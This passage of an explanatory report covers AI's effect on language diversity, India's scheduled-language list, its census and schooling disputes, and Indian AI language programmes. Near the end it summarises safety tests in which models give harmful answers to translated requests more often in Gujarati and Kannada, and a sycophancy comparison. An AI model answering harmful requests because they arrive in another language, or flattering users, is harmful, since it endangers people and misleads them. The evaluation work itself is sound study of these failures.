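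It is harder to tell how much published writing has changed. Utami and Sasano collected 1,200 summaries of papers in computational linguistics by authors from eight groups, including Japanese, Korean, French, and British and American English. If writers keep traces of their native language, a program should be able to tell the groups apart. Guessing would be right one time in eight. These are the results for the oldest and newest papers:

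| Program | 2015 or earlier | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 72.8% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 71.8% | 59.0% |

Most of the drop came before ChatGPT. Accuracy fell significantly between papers up to 2015 and those from 2016 to 2022, after Google introduced a much better translation system. The further fall after 2022 was small enough to be chance. AI writing assistants therefore seem to have continued a trend that machine translation, or something else at about the same time, had already started.

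The details suggest a new common style more than a move to native English. French, German and Italian authors began to use fewer articles like "the" and "a", whereas Utami and Sasano might have expected Japanese, Chinese and Korean authors to use more over time. The latter three languages have no articles, and their speakers tend to use fewer of them in English. The trend is not universal, since Chinese and French authors remained about as easy to identify as before.

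The native-language labels are estimates, since Utami and Sasano inferred them from each author's name and the country of their university. A researcher with a Korean name who works in Seoul, for example, counts as a native speaker of Korean. Topics in the field have also changed quickly, which could make newer papers harder to classify even if their authors' habits had not changed. However, when Utami and Sasano had recent models rewrite the summaries, accuracy fell further than it had between the periods, so heavier use of AI could remove more traces of authors' native languages than it has so far.

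If people publish what they write with AI, later models will train on it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) mathematically models this loop, in which writers move towards a shared language model's style while the model moves towards theirs. Machine translation has created a smaller version of the loop in some small Wikipedias. The paper describes what could happen under its assumptions, but does not measure how fast it is happening. It also notes that some convergence is useful, because shared conventions make text clearer and easier to judge. A Korean scientist whose English no longer sounds Korean may lose a personal style but also avoid a reviewer's prejudice.

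### The case that AI helps people keep their language

Translation and speech tools could have the opposite effect, helping people keep speaking smaller languages. People usually learn a dominant language because they need it for school, work or dealing with officials. If a phone can translate a tax form into Occitan and the answers back into French, an Occitan speaker has one less reason to switch to French. Someone who speaks a language but never learned to write it could dictate instead.

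Grégoire saw this possibility and disliked it. In January 1790 the revolutionary parliament had ordered the translation of its decrees into local languages. Grégoire granted that this had been useful, but wanted it to stop eventually, because it would prolong the life of languages that the government meant to eliminate. He also objected that translation was expensive and slowed the government down, and that local languages lacked words for politics.

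Machine translation has removed much of the first two objections. The third still applies in part, since models translate poorly into many languages with little text. If a language has no agreed word for "mortgage", people need to choose one, as Soviet linguists did for scientific terms in the smaller languages they developed. Some communities also want a say over the recordings that speech tools require.

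In the Abrams–Strogatz equation, good translation would raise the status of the smaller language. If its status rose from 0.4 to 0.5, the language would need half the population to speak it, instead of 79%, to avoid decline. This is as speculative as the earlier illustration, and the effect could be the opposite, because English speakers would get the same tools and might then see even less reason to learn Welsh or Zulu.

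The two effects can also occur together. A researcher in Tokyo can now draft a paper in Japanese and have software translate it. This keeps Japanese in use for scientific work, but it probably also helps explain why English papers by Japanese authors have become harder to recognise as such.

So far, the case for translation tools rests on reasoning, much like the claim that AI makes people switch languages. A direct test would offer a reliable speech translator in some local government offices but not in similar ones nearby. Researchers could then count how many visitors use their own language in each office, and ask the visitors a few years later whether their children speak it.

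## India's list of scheduled languages

The Eighth Schedule of India's Constitution lists 22 languages, and the government now builds much of its language AI around them, according to the Press Information Bureau's *22 Languages, Digitally Reimagined* (2025). The list has no fixed criteria for inclusion. Parliament has added languages when campaigns for them succeeded, and several with millions of speakers are still missing. The list dates from a compromise over Hindi that Tamil Nadu and the central government still argue about.

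### The compromise on Hindi and English

Language was one of the most divisive subjects in the Constituent Assembly, which wrote India's Constitution. Many northern members wanted Hindi to replace English quickly. Southern members feared that their constituents, most of whom knew no Hindi, would lose government jobs to native speakers. Others preferred Hindustani, the everyday speech that Hindi and Urdu share, but they lost support after the 1947 partition of India and Pakistan.

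In September 1949 the Assembly accepted a compromise drafted by K. M. Munshi and N. Gopalaswami Ayyangar. Hindi became the official language of the Union, meaning the central government, and India got no national language. English would continue alongside Hindi for 15 years, until January 1965. Articles 343 to 351 contain the details:

| Article | Main rule |
|---|---|
| 343 | Hindi is the Union's official language. English continues for 15 years, or longer if Parliament decides. |
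| 344 | A commission with members for the listed languages advises on the move to Hindi. |
| 345 | Each state chooses its own official language or languages. |
| 346 | States use the Union's official language with each other and with the Union. |
| 347 | The President can order a state to recognise a language if a substantial part of its people want this. |
| 348 | The higher courts use English until Parliament decides otherwise. |
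| 349 | For 15 years, bills to change the language of courts and laws need the President's approval. |
| 350 | Anyone can petition officials in any language used in the Union or the state. |
| 351 | The Union must promote Hindi and enrich it from the other listed languages, taking new words mainly from Sanskrit. |

A 1956 amendment added Article 350A, which tells states to try to offer primary schooling in the mother tongue to children of linguistic minorities.

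### New states and the protests of 1965

India's provinces in 1950 mostly followed British administrative borders. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru hesitated to redraw them by language so soon after partition. In December 1952 Potti Sriramulu died after fasting for a Telugu-speaking state, riots followed, and the government created Andhra within a year. In November 1956 it redrew most of the map into 14 states and six territories, largely along language lines.

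Languages with their own state gained schools, offices and publishers, but Bhili and Gondi, whose speakers were divided among several states by the new borders, gained very little.

In 1963, Parliament passed the Official Languages Act, under which English "may" continue to be used after the 1965 deadline. Critics in the south wanted "shall", because a later government could read "may" as permission to stop. Nehru had promised that English would stay as long as non-Hindi speakers wanted it, but he died in 1964.

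Students in Madras, now Tamil Nadu, began large protests in January 1965, the day before Hindi was to become India's main official language. Several people burned themselves to death, and police fired on crowds. About 70 people died by official estimates, and unofficial ones are far higher. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri then repeated Nehru's promise, and an amendment passed in December 1967 made it law. English stays in official use until every state that has not adopted Hindi votes to end the use of English, so any one of them can block the change. By the time the amendment passed, the DMK, a party that had opposed Hindi, governed Madras.

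### What the list does and how it grew

The Constitution gives the Eighth Schedule only two uses. Article 344 requires the official language commission to include members representing the listed languages, and Article 351 names those languages as a source for enriching Hindi. Listing does not make a language an official language of the Union, and a state can make an unlisted language official, as Mizoram has done with Mizo.

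Most of the practical benefits of being listed came later. Candidates for the senior civil service can write their main examination in any listed language. Ministries also tend to use the list to choose which languages a programme covers. In Down To Earth's *Gondi language*, campaigners complained that a government project for typing Indian languages on computers covered the 22 scheduled languages but not Gondi.

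| In force | Amendment | Languages added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Original list | Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Kashmiri, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Sanskrit, Tamil, Telugu, Urdu | 14 |
| 1967 | 21st | Sindhi | 15 |
| 1992 | 71st | Konkani, Manipuri, Nepali | 18 |
| 2004 | 92nd | Bodo, Dogri, Maithili, Santali | 22 |

Sindhi speakers had a particular grievance. Most were refugees from Sindh, which had become part of Pakistan, so no Indian state would look after their language.

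Konkani's supporters first had to persuade people that it was not a dialect of Marathi. Goa made it an official language in 1987, after violent protests, and India listed it five years later. Nepali speakers had campaigned since 1956 to have their language listed, against politicians who considered it foreign. In Manipur, literary and student groups pressed for the listing of Manipuri, which its speakers also call Meitei.

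Bodo entered the list through a peace agreement. Armed groups in Assam had fought for a separate Bodo state, and in the February 2003 agreement the central government promised to consider listing the language. The bill it introduced that August covered only Bodo. After long campaigns, supporters of Dogri, Maithili and Santali got their languages added before Parliament voted in December.

### No criteria and no timetable

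The government has twice asked a committee to work out objective criteria for the list, under Ashok Pahwa in 1996 and Sitakant Mohapatra in 2003, but it adopted no rule from either. In a reply quoted in Forward Press' *No place for tribal languages in constitution* (2018), a minister said it is hard to fix a test for telling languages and dialects apart because they keep changing under social, economic and political influences. The Mohapatra committee also advised against changing the Union's official languages, according to Udayavani's *No plans to include Tulu in 8th Schedule*.

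In February 2014 the Ministry of Home Affairs (2014) told Parliament that it had received demands to add 38 more languages to the list, including Bhojpuri and Angika. Members of Parliament have since asked about Rajasthani, Tulu and Karbi, among others. In July 2025 the government still said it had no fixed criteria for adding languages and could not set a time frame, according to ThePrint's *No timeframe for considering demands for inclusion of languages in 8th Schedule* (2025).

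One advantage of having no criteria is that Parliament can add a language that a rule would miss, such as Sindhi. But campaigners cannot find out what they would have to prove, and speakers without political allies have little chance of getting their language listed. Forward Press sees the delay as a sign of disdain for tribal people. None of the original 14 languages came from India's tribal communities, although Jaipal Singh, a tribal leader in the Constituent Assembly, had asked for Mundari, Gondi and Oraon to be included.

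### How Bhojpuri becomes Hindi in the census

The latest published figures on India's languages are from 2011, because the government postponed the 2021 census. The Census of India's *Language* (2018) explains how officials turned people's answers into a table.

Indian census workers must write down whatever mother tongue a person names, and may not argue that it is a dialect of something else. People gave 19,569 different names. Officials merged variant names and arrived at 1,369 mother tongues, plus 1,474 names they could not classify. They then grouped the mother tongues into 121 languages, listing separately the 270 mother tongues that had at least 10,000 speakers. This grouping counts 50.6 million Bhojpuri speakers under Hindi.

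Hindi's total depends heavily on the grouping:

| Who counts as a Hindi speaker | Millions | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone grouped under Hindi | 528.3 | 43.6% |
| The same, without Bhojpuri | 477.8 | 39.5% |
| Only people who named Hindi | 322.2 | 26.6% |

The Hindu counts 56 mother tongues under Hindi. Apart from Hindi itself and Bhojpuri, the largest are Rajasthani (25.8 million), Chhattisgarhi (16.2 million) and Magahi (12.7 million). Counted separately, Bhojpuri would be India's eighth-largest language, just behind Urdu and well ahead of Kannada.

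The census office says it groups mother tongues by "the usual linguistic methods". It counts Bhojpuri under Hindi, though linguists usually place Bhojpuri closer to Maithili than to standard Hindi. There are practical reasons for this grouping, since Bhojpuri speakers mostly learn to read and write in Hindi, and many consider their speech a form of it. The census also counted Maithili under Hindi until 1991. It began counting Maithili separately after Parliament voted to list it, without any new discovery about how people in Bihar speak.

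The census records whatever language name people give, so the 26.6% figure probably includes some people who speak Bhojpuri at home but answer "Hindi" because it has more prestige. The table also does not count the many Indians who speak Hindi as a second language.

A large number of reported speakers strengthens Hindi's claim to be India's common language. South First's opinion article *Hindi juggernaut fails to crush Maithili* alleges that the governing BJP resists listing more languages for this reason. It also predicts that more Maithili speakers would report Maithili instead of Hindi if Maithili had official support.

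The census figures give that prediction little support so far. The number of people reporting Maithili rose by 57% between 1991 and 2001, but that census took place almost three years before Parliament voted to list the language. In the following decade the number rose by only 11.5%, while India's population grew by almost 18%. Listing Bhojpuri may still reduce Hindi's total, because officials would probably stop counting all 50.6 million Bhojpuri speakers under Hindi, as they did with Maithili speakers.

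### Sanskrit, Bhili and Gondi

Sanskrit has the fewest speakers of any language on the list, with 24,821 people naming it as their mother tongue in 2011. Bhili, which is not on the list, had about 420 times as many.

| Language | Scheduled? | Speakers in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanskrit | Yes | 24,821 |
| Bodo | Yes | 1,482,929 |
| Manipuri | Yes | 1,761,079 |
| Tulu | No | 1,846,427 |
| Dogri | Yes | 2,596,767 |
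| Gondi | No | 2,984,453 |
| Bhili | No | 10,413,637 |

Gondi has more speakers than seven of the scheduled languages, and Bhili has more speakers than nine of them. The Bhili total depends on counting several reported names as one language. Only 3.2 million people gave the name Bhili or Bhilodi, another 3.4 million said Wagdi, and the rest gave names such as Barel and Bhilali.

Sanskrit's defenders can reply that it shouldn't be judged by how many people speak it at home. It has an enormous literature, Hindus across the country use it in worship, and most major Indian languages have borrowed from it. The count of speakers is also unreliable. It fell from 49,736 in 1991 to 14,135 in 2001 and then rose by three-quarters, which is too erratic for a language that parents pass on to children. Some people probably name Sanskrit as their language out of attachment to it.

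That defence explains why Sanskrit is on the list, but not why Bhili and Gondi are missing. Both lack an agreed written standard, which would make examinations and textbooks harder to produce. Yet Santali also had several competing scripts when Parliament listed it. A minimum number of speakers would not justify the present list either. If Parliament set the minimum low enough to keep Bodo, then Bhili, Gondi, Kurukh, Khandeshi and Tulu would all qualify, and Sanskrit would not.

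The census puts 96.7% of Indians under a scheduled language, but its Hindi total includes people who named other mother tongues. Without them, the figure would be about 80%. In Nagaland, Mizoram and Meghalaya, over 85% of people have a mother tongue outside the list.

### Tamil Nadu and the third language

The conflict over Hindi continues in schools. A 1968 national policy set out a three-language formula, under which pupils in Hindi-speaking states would learn Hindi, English and another modern Indian language, preferably a southern one. Pupils elsewhere would learn their regional language, Hindi and English. Tamil Nadu refused, and its government schools have taught Tamil and English ever since. Many northern schools chose Sanskrit over a southern language.

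The National Education Policy of 2020 still calls for three languages but no longer names Hindi as one of them. At least two must be native to India, and the policy promises not to impose any language on a state. Tamil Nadu still objects. In June 2026 its governor, reading out the elected government's programme, confirmed that the state would keep two languages, according to News Today's *'TN opposes NEP'* (2026). The state also wants lawyers to be able to plead in Tamil in the Madras High Court, where Article 348 still gives English priority.

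India's Supreme Court is hearing two cases on the subject. One concerns Navodaya schools, free boarding schools that the central government runs mainly for rural children. The Madras High Court had ordered Tamil Nadu to allow one in every district, and the state appealed. The other concerns the Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), a national examination board whose schools operate alongside those of the states. On 15 May 2026 the board ordered its schools to teach three languages in Classes 6 to 9, five weeks after postponing the requirement until 2029–30. Roy's *Three-language policy* reports that parents and teachers sued because schools lacked trained teachers and textbooks.

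Tamil Nadu's government argues that the state should set its own schooling policy and that a third language burdens pupils. The leader of the Congress party there also credits the two-language policy with the state's social and economic progress, according to a July 2026 article in the Tamil newspaper Maalai Malar. Tamil Nadu is one of India's more prosperous states, but it differs from the others in so many ways that its success is weak evidence of how many languages schools should teach.

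A stronger argument is that the new rule asks more of some pupils than others. A Hindi-speaking pupil can meet it with Hindi, English and Sanskrit, which shares its script and much of its vocabulary with Hindi. A Tamil-speaking pupil who takes Tamil and English must add another Indian language, probably in an unfamiliar script. The added language will often be Hindi, because schools can find Hindi teachers and textbooks more easily than Bengali or Marathi ones.

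The central government's supporters answer that nobody has to choose Hindi. At a hearing in July, Justice B. V. Nagarathna made the same point and asked the state what was wrong with Sanskrit, according to The Pioneer's *SC flags third language timing* (2026). She also criticised the central government for introducing a new language as late as Class 9 and suggested Class 5 or 6. Her point about choice fits the national policy better than the Navodaya schools, whose three languages include Hindi.

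The case for admitting the schools does not depend on Hindi, though. The High Court found that they were compatible with Tamil Nadu's law on learning Tamil, and that a blanket refusal limited pupils' choice of school. Families who can afford private CBSE schools in Tamil Nadu already have access to a third language, so keeping out free boarding schools mostly affects rural families who cannot afford private ones.

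In September the Supreme Court leaned towards the central government in one case and against it in the other. On the 17th it told Tamil Nadu, "You have to change your mindset" (Choudhury, *Change mindset on Hindi; you can't alienate Delhi*). It gave the state three months to identify land in every district and urged it to hold talks with the central government (Hindustan Times, *'Hindi can't be barred from Tamil Nadu'*, 2026). On the 28th a different group of judges overruled the central government and decided that some 2.8 million Class 6 pupils won't have to pass a board examination in a third language in Class 10, an exemption older pupils already had. The Class 6 pupils must still study the language.

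## India's AI programmes and the languages they serve

Since 2022 India's government has paid for translation software, speech recordings and several large language models, mostly for the 22 scheduled languages. Developers tend to start with the same nine widely spoken languages. Some now say that their models support all 22, but outsiders have tested far fewer. There is little public evidence on whether the Indian models are better in Indian languages than the best foreign ones, though quality is not the only argument for state funding.

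### Bhashini, a public translation service

The government launched Bhashini in July 2022, according to the Press Information Bureau. Bhashini supplies translation and speech software that ministries and companies can use to add languages to their websites and phone lines.

Suppose a farmer phones a crop insurance service and asks a question in Odia. One program turns the speech into text, and another translates the text into English so that the service can look up the answer. The service then translates the answer into Odia and reads it aloud. If each of these four steps works 90% of the time, the whole exchange works only about 66% of the time.

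In February 2026 Bhashini handled speech in 22 languages and text in 36, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages* (2026). It had also completed over 4 billion inferences. An inference is one run of a model, so the farmer's call would count as four. The total measures how much the platform is used, not how many people it has helped or how often it was right.

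Individual services often offer fewer languages than the platform does. At the Maha Kumbh, a huge Hindu festival held in 2025, pilgrims could ask a Bhashini chatbot for directions in 11 languages.

Bhashini has 246 million sentence pairs matched across languages for training translation models, according to a government reply in the Parliament of India. Construction World's *Bhashini Samudaye Onboards Over 10,000 Contributors* reports that over 10,000 people and organisations have signed up to create and label more data.

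### How AI4Bharat records speech

Much of the speech data comes from AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. A grant from Bhashini pays for its translators, transcribers and reviewers, and charities linked to the technology billionaire Nandan Nilekani pay for much of the rest. *IndicVoices* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group recorded 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 people in 145 districts, covering all 22 scheduled languages.

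In each district, one or two people with good local contacts find participants. Five to seven coordinators, typically young graduates who speak the language, then sit with the participants while they record on their own phones. About half of the coordinators are women, so that female participants feel comfortable. Participants read sentences aloud, give commands to imaginary banking and shopping apps, answer questions on subjects they choose, and act out phone conversations. People who can't read skip the reading tasks.

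Commercial agencies could organise this work for languages such as Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, but they had little presence where people speak Dogri, Manipuri or Santali. For those languages, AI4Bharat turned to language foundations, universities and experienced social workers. It ran several pilots in some languages before finding a suitable partner.

Participants receive half a day's wage at the local rate for a session of one to four hours. Javed and colleagues do not give the sum in rupees. Each person contributed about 27 minutes of speech on average. Recording more people for five minutes each would have captured more voices, but each would still have earned half a day's wage.

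Even so, speakers' pay is probably a small part of the cost. Recording 100 hours of speech would take about 220 speakers. If half a day's wage were ₹300 (an invented figure), paying them would cost roughly ₹66,000, or less than $1,000. The project employed 1,893 people, including 700 transcribers, and every transcript went through two rounds of review.

By December 2025 the collection had grown to 23,700 hours of speech by 51,000 speakers in over 400 districts, according to the *IndicVoices* page on AIKosh, the government's data portal. AI4Bharat had transcribed 11,200 of those hours, according to the *IndicVoices* download page. The collection still covered only the 22 scheduled languages.

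### Starting from a list or from a map

Another project, VAANI, chose where to record instead of starting from the scheduled languages. The Indian Institute of Science, its technology park ARTPARK and Google DeepMind picked 165 districts that together cover many of the languages in the 2011 census. Local teams asked people to describe pictures in the language they use at home. This method also works for people who can't read and for languages that nobody writes. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 31,255 hours of speech from 158,441 people in 105 languages.

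The two approaches produced very different collections:

| Language | Scheduled? | IndicVoices, transcribed hours for training (2024) | VAANI, recorded hours (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Yes | 65 | 14,868 |
| Bengali | Yes | 100 | 2,378 |
| Maithili | Yes | 100 | 469 |
| Bodo | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| Santali | Yes | 86 | 7 |
| Dogri | Yes | 65 | 0.35 |
| Sanskrit | Yes | 45 | 0 |
| Bhojpuri | No | 0 | 482 |
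| Gondi | No | 0 | 9.6 |
| Bhili | No | 0 | 3.1 |

Collecting speech from the list of scheduled languages produced more transcribed speech in Bodo than in Hindi. Collecting it by location added Bhojpuri and dozens of other unscheduled languages, but 48% of those recordings are in Hindi. Many languages also have too little speech to train much. Pulikodan and colleagues had transcribed about 17 minutes of Gondi and 10 minutes of Bhili.

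Some Bhojpuri speakers were probably counted as Hindi speakers here, as happens in the census. Nine of the districts, including Saran and Gorakhpur, are in the region where Bhojpuri is the main local language, and together they supplied about 1,870 hours of recordings. Even if all 482 hours of Bhojpuri came from those nine districts, they would make up only about a quarter of that total. Some people may have switched to Hindi when recorded, and others may have spoken Bhojpuri but called it Hindi.

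In September 2026 AI4Bharat and Bodhan AI, an education centre at IIT Madras, released a speech recogniser for 27 Indian languages, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* (2026). It covers languages outside the scheduled list, and anyone can download and adapt it.

### Money and computing for national models

The government set up the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about ₹104 billion, or a little over $1 billion), according to Free Press Journal's *BharatGen AI To Complete Text Models In 22 Indian Languages This Month*. The money covers much more than language, including training courses and start-ups. Indian developers can rent over 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, for ₹65 an hour each, well below commercial prices.

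By July 2026 the government had chosen to support 20 proposals for national models, 12 of them large and eight small. It had also approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects of all kinds, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), which reports a minister's written reply to Parliament. All 38,000 chips running day and night would use that many hours in about ten days, so the total may leave out some of the computing given to model developers.

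### Three national models and their languages

**BharatGen**, a government-owned project led by IIT Bombay, began in September 2024. In August 2025 it supported nine languages: Hindi, Marathi, Tamil, Malayalam, Bengali, Punjabi, Gujarati, Telugu and Kannada. According to Greater Kashmir, it was to reach 15 by December 2025, adding "Assamese, Maithili, Nepali, Odia, Sanskrit, Sindhi, and others". Lokmat Times (2025) reported that the science minister, Jitendra Singh, had promised all 22 scheduled languages by June 2026.

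Those six languages already bring the total to 15, which suggests that Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Manipuri, Santali and Urdu were added last. Most of these have relatively few speakers and little text. Urdu's place among them is surprising because it has about 50 million speakers in India and a large modern literature. Sanskrit was added before Urdu though it has very few speakers, perhaps because it has more political support under the present government. Urdu's Arabic-based script may also have made it harder to add.

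Free Press Journal reported that Singh later told Parliament BharatGen would finish its text models for all 22 languages by the end of that month. Param2 is the text model meant to cover them. Speech and image models were available in 15 languages, and Singh said the project could add dialects and unscheduled languages when it had more data.

Sarvam, a private company in Bengaluru, received ₹246.72 crore (roughly $27 million) in money and computing under the IndiaAI Mission, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). The government counts Sarvam's two main text models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, among the mission's leading results.

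Sarvam's speech recogniser handles all 22 of India's scheduled languages and speech that mixes languages, but its speech generator handles only 11. The system it is building for Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme, will work in ten. Someone could therefore dictate text to Sarvam's software in Bodo but be unable to use the Aadhaar system in that language.

**Chariot-1** is the newest of the three. The government launched it on 26 November 2026, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The largest version has 10.7 billion parameters, and the smallest has 745 million and can run on a phone, according to Faisal's *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (2026). Chariot-1's speech generator covers English and ten Indian languages: the first nine that BharatGen covered, plus Odia.

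Chariot converts text in Indian scripts to a shared alphabet before it reaches the model. Most of these scripts descend from the same ancient one, so Hindi, Bengali and Tamil have different but corresponding signs for the sound "ka". Chariot gives such signs a common code, reducing 1,012 characters in 12 scripts to 350 letters. Related words in Hindi and Bengali can then have similar encodings, which may help the model apply what it learns from one language to the other.

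Chariot reports a 5% to 8% improvement in Indian languages for the same computing power, and up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokeniser. The token figure depends heavily on which OpenAI tokeniser Chariot compared against, because the newer ones are far more efficient in Hindi.

### The same nine languages

Foreign companies choose similar languages. In August 2025 Anthropic began collecting better training data in ten Indian languages, which Anthropic (2026) describes as among the most widely spoken in the country. They are BharatGen's first nine and Urdu. OpenAI's IndQA test covers the same nine and Odia.

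All of these languages have tens of millions of speakers, official status in at least one state, and many newspapers and books. The number of speakers alone does not explain the list. Bhojpuri, when counted separately from Hindi, has more speakers than Kannada, Malayalam or Punjabi, but it appears in none of the four selections. It has no state of its own and is not in the Eighth Schedule.

Companies have a commercial reason to start with widely spoken languages, and India is the second-largest market for the website and app of Anthropic's Claude. A government programme could make up for this by starting with languages that companies neglect, but BharatGen began with nine that Anthropic was also working on.

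Some developers say their newer projects cover every scheduled language from the start. EKA-1, a model that the IndiaAI Mission released in November 2026, covers all 22 and English, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). Its developer, Soket, says it designed the model for banking, financial services and cybersecurity, which are unlikely to be the first needs of most Santali or Bodo speakers.

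### Adi Vaani and tribal languages

The Ministry of Tribal Affairs has a trial version of its own translator, Adi Vaani. It translates between Hindi or English and the tribal languages Santali, Bhili, Mundari and Gondi. It can also turn speech into text, and officials have used it to subtitle public notices. Of the four, only Santali is a scheduled language, so Adi Vaani covers languages that BharatGen, Sarvam and Chariot have left out.

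The Press Information Bureau gives no accuracy figures for the translation app. Accuracy matters more here than in most apps, because someone who reads a health notice in Gondi and knows little Hindi can't check the translation against the original. The shortage of recordings in VAANI also suggests that developers would find little existing material in these languages.

### What "supported" can mean

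A developer can truthfully say that a model supports a language if it accepts the language and produces something in reply. Speech recognition shows how little that can mean, because it has a simple measure, the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken × 100%

If someone says ten words and the program gets two wrong, misses one and adds one, the rate is 40%. The rate can exceed 100% if the program adds many words.

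In 2024 Javed and colleagues compared four foreign systems with their own model, IndicASR. A dash means they gave no result for the language.

| Language | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Meta | IndicASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 20.5% | 27.2% | 34.0% | 38.9% | 15.0% |
| Telugu | 40.3% | 53.3% | 151.9% | 62.4% | 26.8% |
| Sindhi | 99.8% | – | 92.6% | – | 29.6% |
| Santali | – | – | – | – | 35.4% |
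| Kashmiri | – | – | – | – | 39.3% |

OpenAI's system "supported" Telugu, but its Telugu transcripts were useless. The high error rates for Sindhi may have a different cause. People write Sindhi in two scripts, and AI4Bharat's examples are in Devanagari, so a correct transcript in the Arabic script could count as almost entirely wrong.

IndicASR was the first model to cover all 22 languages, but it got more than one word in three wrong in Santali and Kashmiri. It also had an advantage, since AI4Bharat trained and tested it on parts of the same collection. All these systems are now old, so the figures don't show which is best today.

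The next table shows which languages five national programmes cover and whether three outside tests of language models include them. The programmes are BharatGen, Bhashini's speech service, Sarvam's speech recogniser, Chariot-1's speech generator and Adi Vaani. The tests are IndQA, the MultiJail set of harmful requests, and CompositeHarm, a safety test from *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The table assumes that Bhashini's 22 spoken languages are the scheduled ones.

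| Language | Text | Speech | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | BharatGen (first nine) | Bhashini, Sarvam, Chariot | IndQA, CompositeHarm |
| Bengali | BharatGen (first nine) | Bhashini, Sarvam, Chariot | IndQA, MultiJail |
| Odia | BharatGen (next six) | Bhashini, Sarvam, Chariot | IndQA |
| Assamese | BharatGen (next six) | Bhashini, Sarvam | CompositeHarm |
| Maithili | BharatGen (next six) | Bhashini, Sarvam | None |
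| Sanskrit | BharatGen (next six) | Bhashini, Sarvam | None |
| Urdu | BharatGen (last seven) | Bhashini, Sarvam | None |
| Bodo | BharatGen (last seven) | Bhashini, Sarvam | None |
| Santali | BharatGen (last seven), Adi Vaani | Bhashini, Sarvam, Adi Vaani | None |
| Gondi (unscheduled) | Adi Vaani | Adi Vaani | None |
| Bhili (unscheduled) | Adi Vaani | Adi Vaani | None |
| Bhojpuri (unscheduled) | None | None | None |

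Even where tests exist, most published results are for foreign models. OpenAI used IndQA to test its own models, and researchers have used the other two tests on American and Chinese models. There are several official statements that a model supports Bodo, but no results from any of these tests to show how well it works.

### Safety tests in Indian languages

Shukla and colleagues tested three small or mid-sized open models on 280 English requests and their translations into five Indian languages. Students fluent in each language corrected the machine translations, and another model judged the answers. The table gives averages for the three models. The last column is the share remaining after the first two.

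| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

The three models gave harmful answers over four times as often in Gujarati and Kannada as in English. Much of that comes from one model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which gave harmful answers more than 45% of the time in both languages. The other two must have averaged below about 11% in each.

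The figures from Shukla and colleagues don't fit well with their conclusion that safety weakens as a language becomes more distant from English. The models refused more often in Hindi than in English. They also refused at almost the same rate in Gujarati and Kannada, although Gujarati, like its relatives Hindi and Marathi, belongs to the same broad language family as English and Kannada belongs to a different one.

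They also describe a "complete collapse" compared with European languages, but the European figures come from another study, whose models refused 82.7% of English requests. Their own models refused only 39.3% in English, so most of the contrast comes from differences between the studies.

The "neither" column counts vague or unrelated replies and answers that a separate filter blocked. Shukla and colleagues treat these results as a sign of failure in Indian languages and say the figure is much smaller in English, but it is just as large in English as in Gujarati. Half of the requests came from a set designed to accompany pictures, which may explain why so many replies were vague or unrelated.

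CompositeHarm includes discrimination, but its published rates do not separate harms based on caste or religion. Translated tests are also poor at finding these harms. In India a surname, an occupation or a reference to food can identify someone's caste or religion without naming it, and people who write English test questions for American or European audiences have little reason to include such hints. A model could score well on translated hate speech and still miss an insult that Marathi speakers would recognise. To measure these harms, people from the affected communities would need to write the questions in each language, including harmless ones about caste and religion to check for over-refusal.

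### National and frontier models compared

The strongest foreign models score almost as well in Hindi and Bengali as in English on translated exams. But exam scores leave a lot out, and in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that AI models still performed better in English than in Indian languages.

Anthropic is working with Karya, which also recorded speech for VAANI, and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests closer to everyday use. Specialists from the Indian non-profits Digital Green and Adalat AI will help with farming and law respectively. Anthropic intends to publish the tests, so others could use the same questions on Sarvam's or BharatGen's models. It had released no scores when it announced the work.

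The boldest claim by an Indian developer is about speech recognition. In October 2026 Chariot said that in India's ten most spoken languages its speech recogniser was more accurate than Google's, ElevenLabs' and every other rival it had tested, according to Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026). Chariot's program transcribes while the person is still talking, whereas some of the rivals had the whole recording first, which should make their task easier. But Chariot chose the recordings and the rivals, so an independent test could rank them differently.

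One outside result favours an Indian model. In the sycophancy test by Shah and colleagues, Sarvam-M did best of the six models in the group of languages that includes Hindi and Tamil. None of the other five was a frontier model. Sarvam built Sarvam-M by adapting a model from the French company Mistral, so the result supports adapting foreign models as much as building new ones.

### Whether India needs its own models

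Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan argues that India risks becoming a "digital colony". He compared the use of ChatGPT with the colonial cotton trade: "We are exporting data and importing intelligence" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). Foreign companies can learn from Indians' questions and sell the improved models back to them. The United States or China could also restrict access to AI during a dispute.

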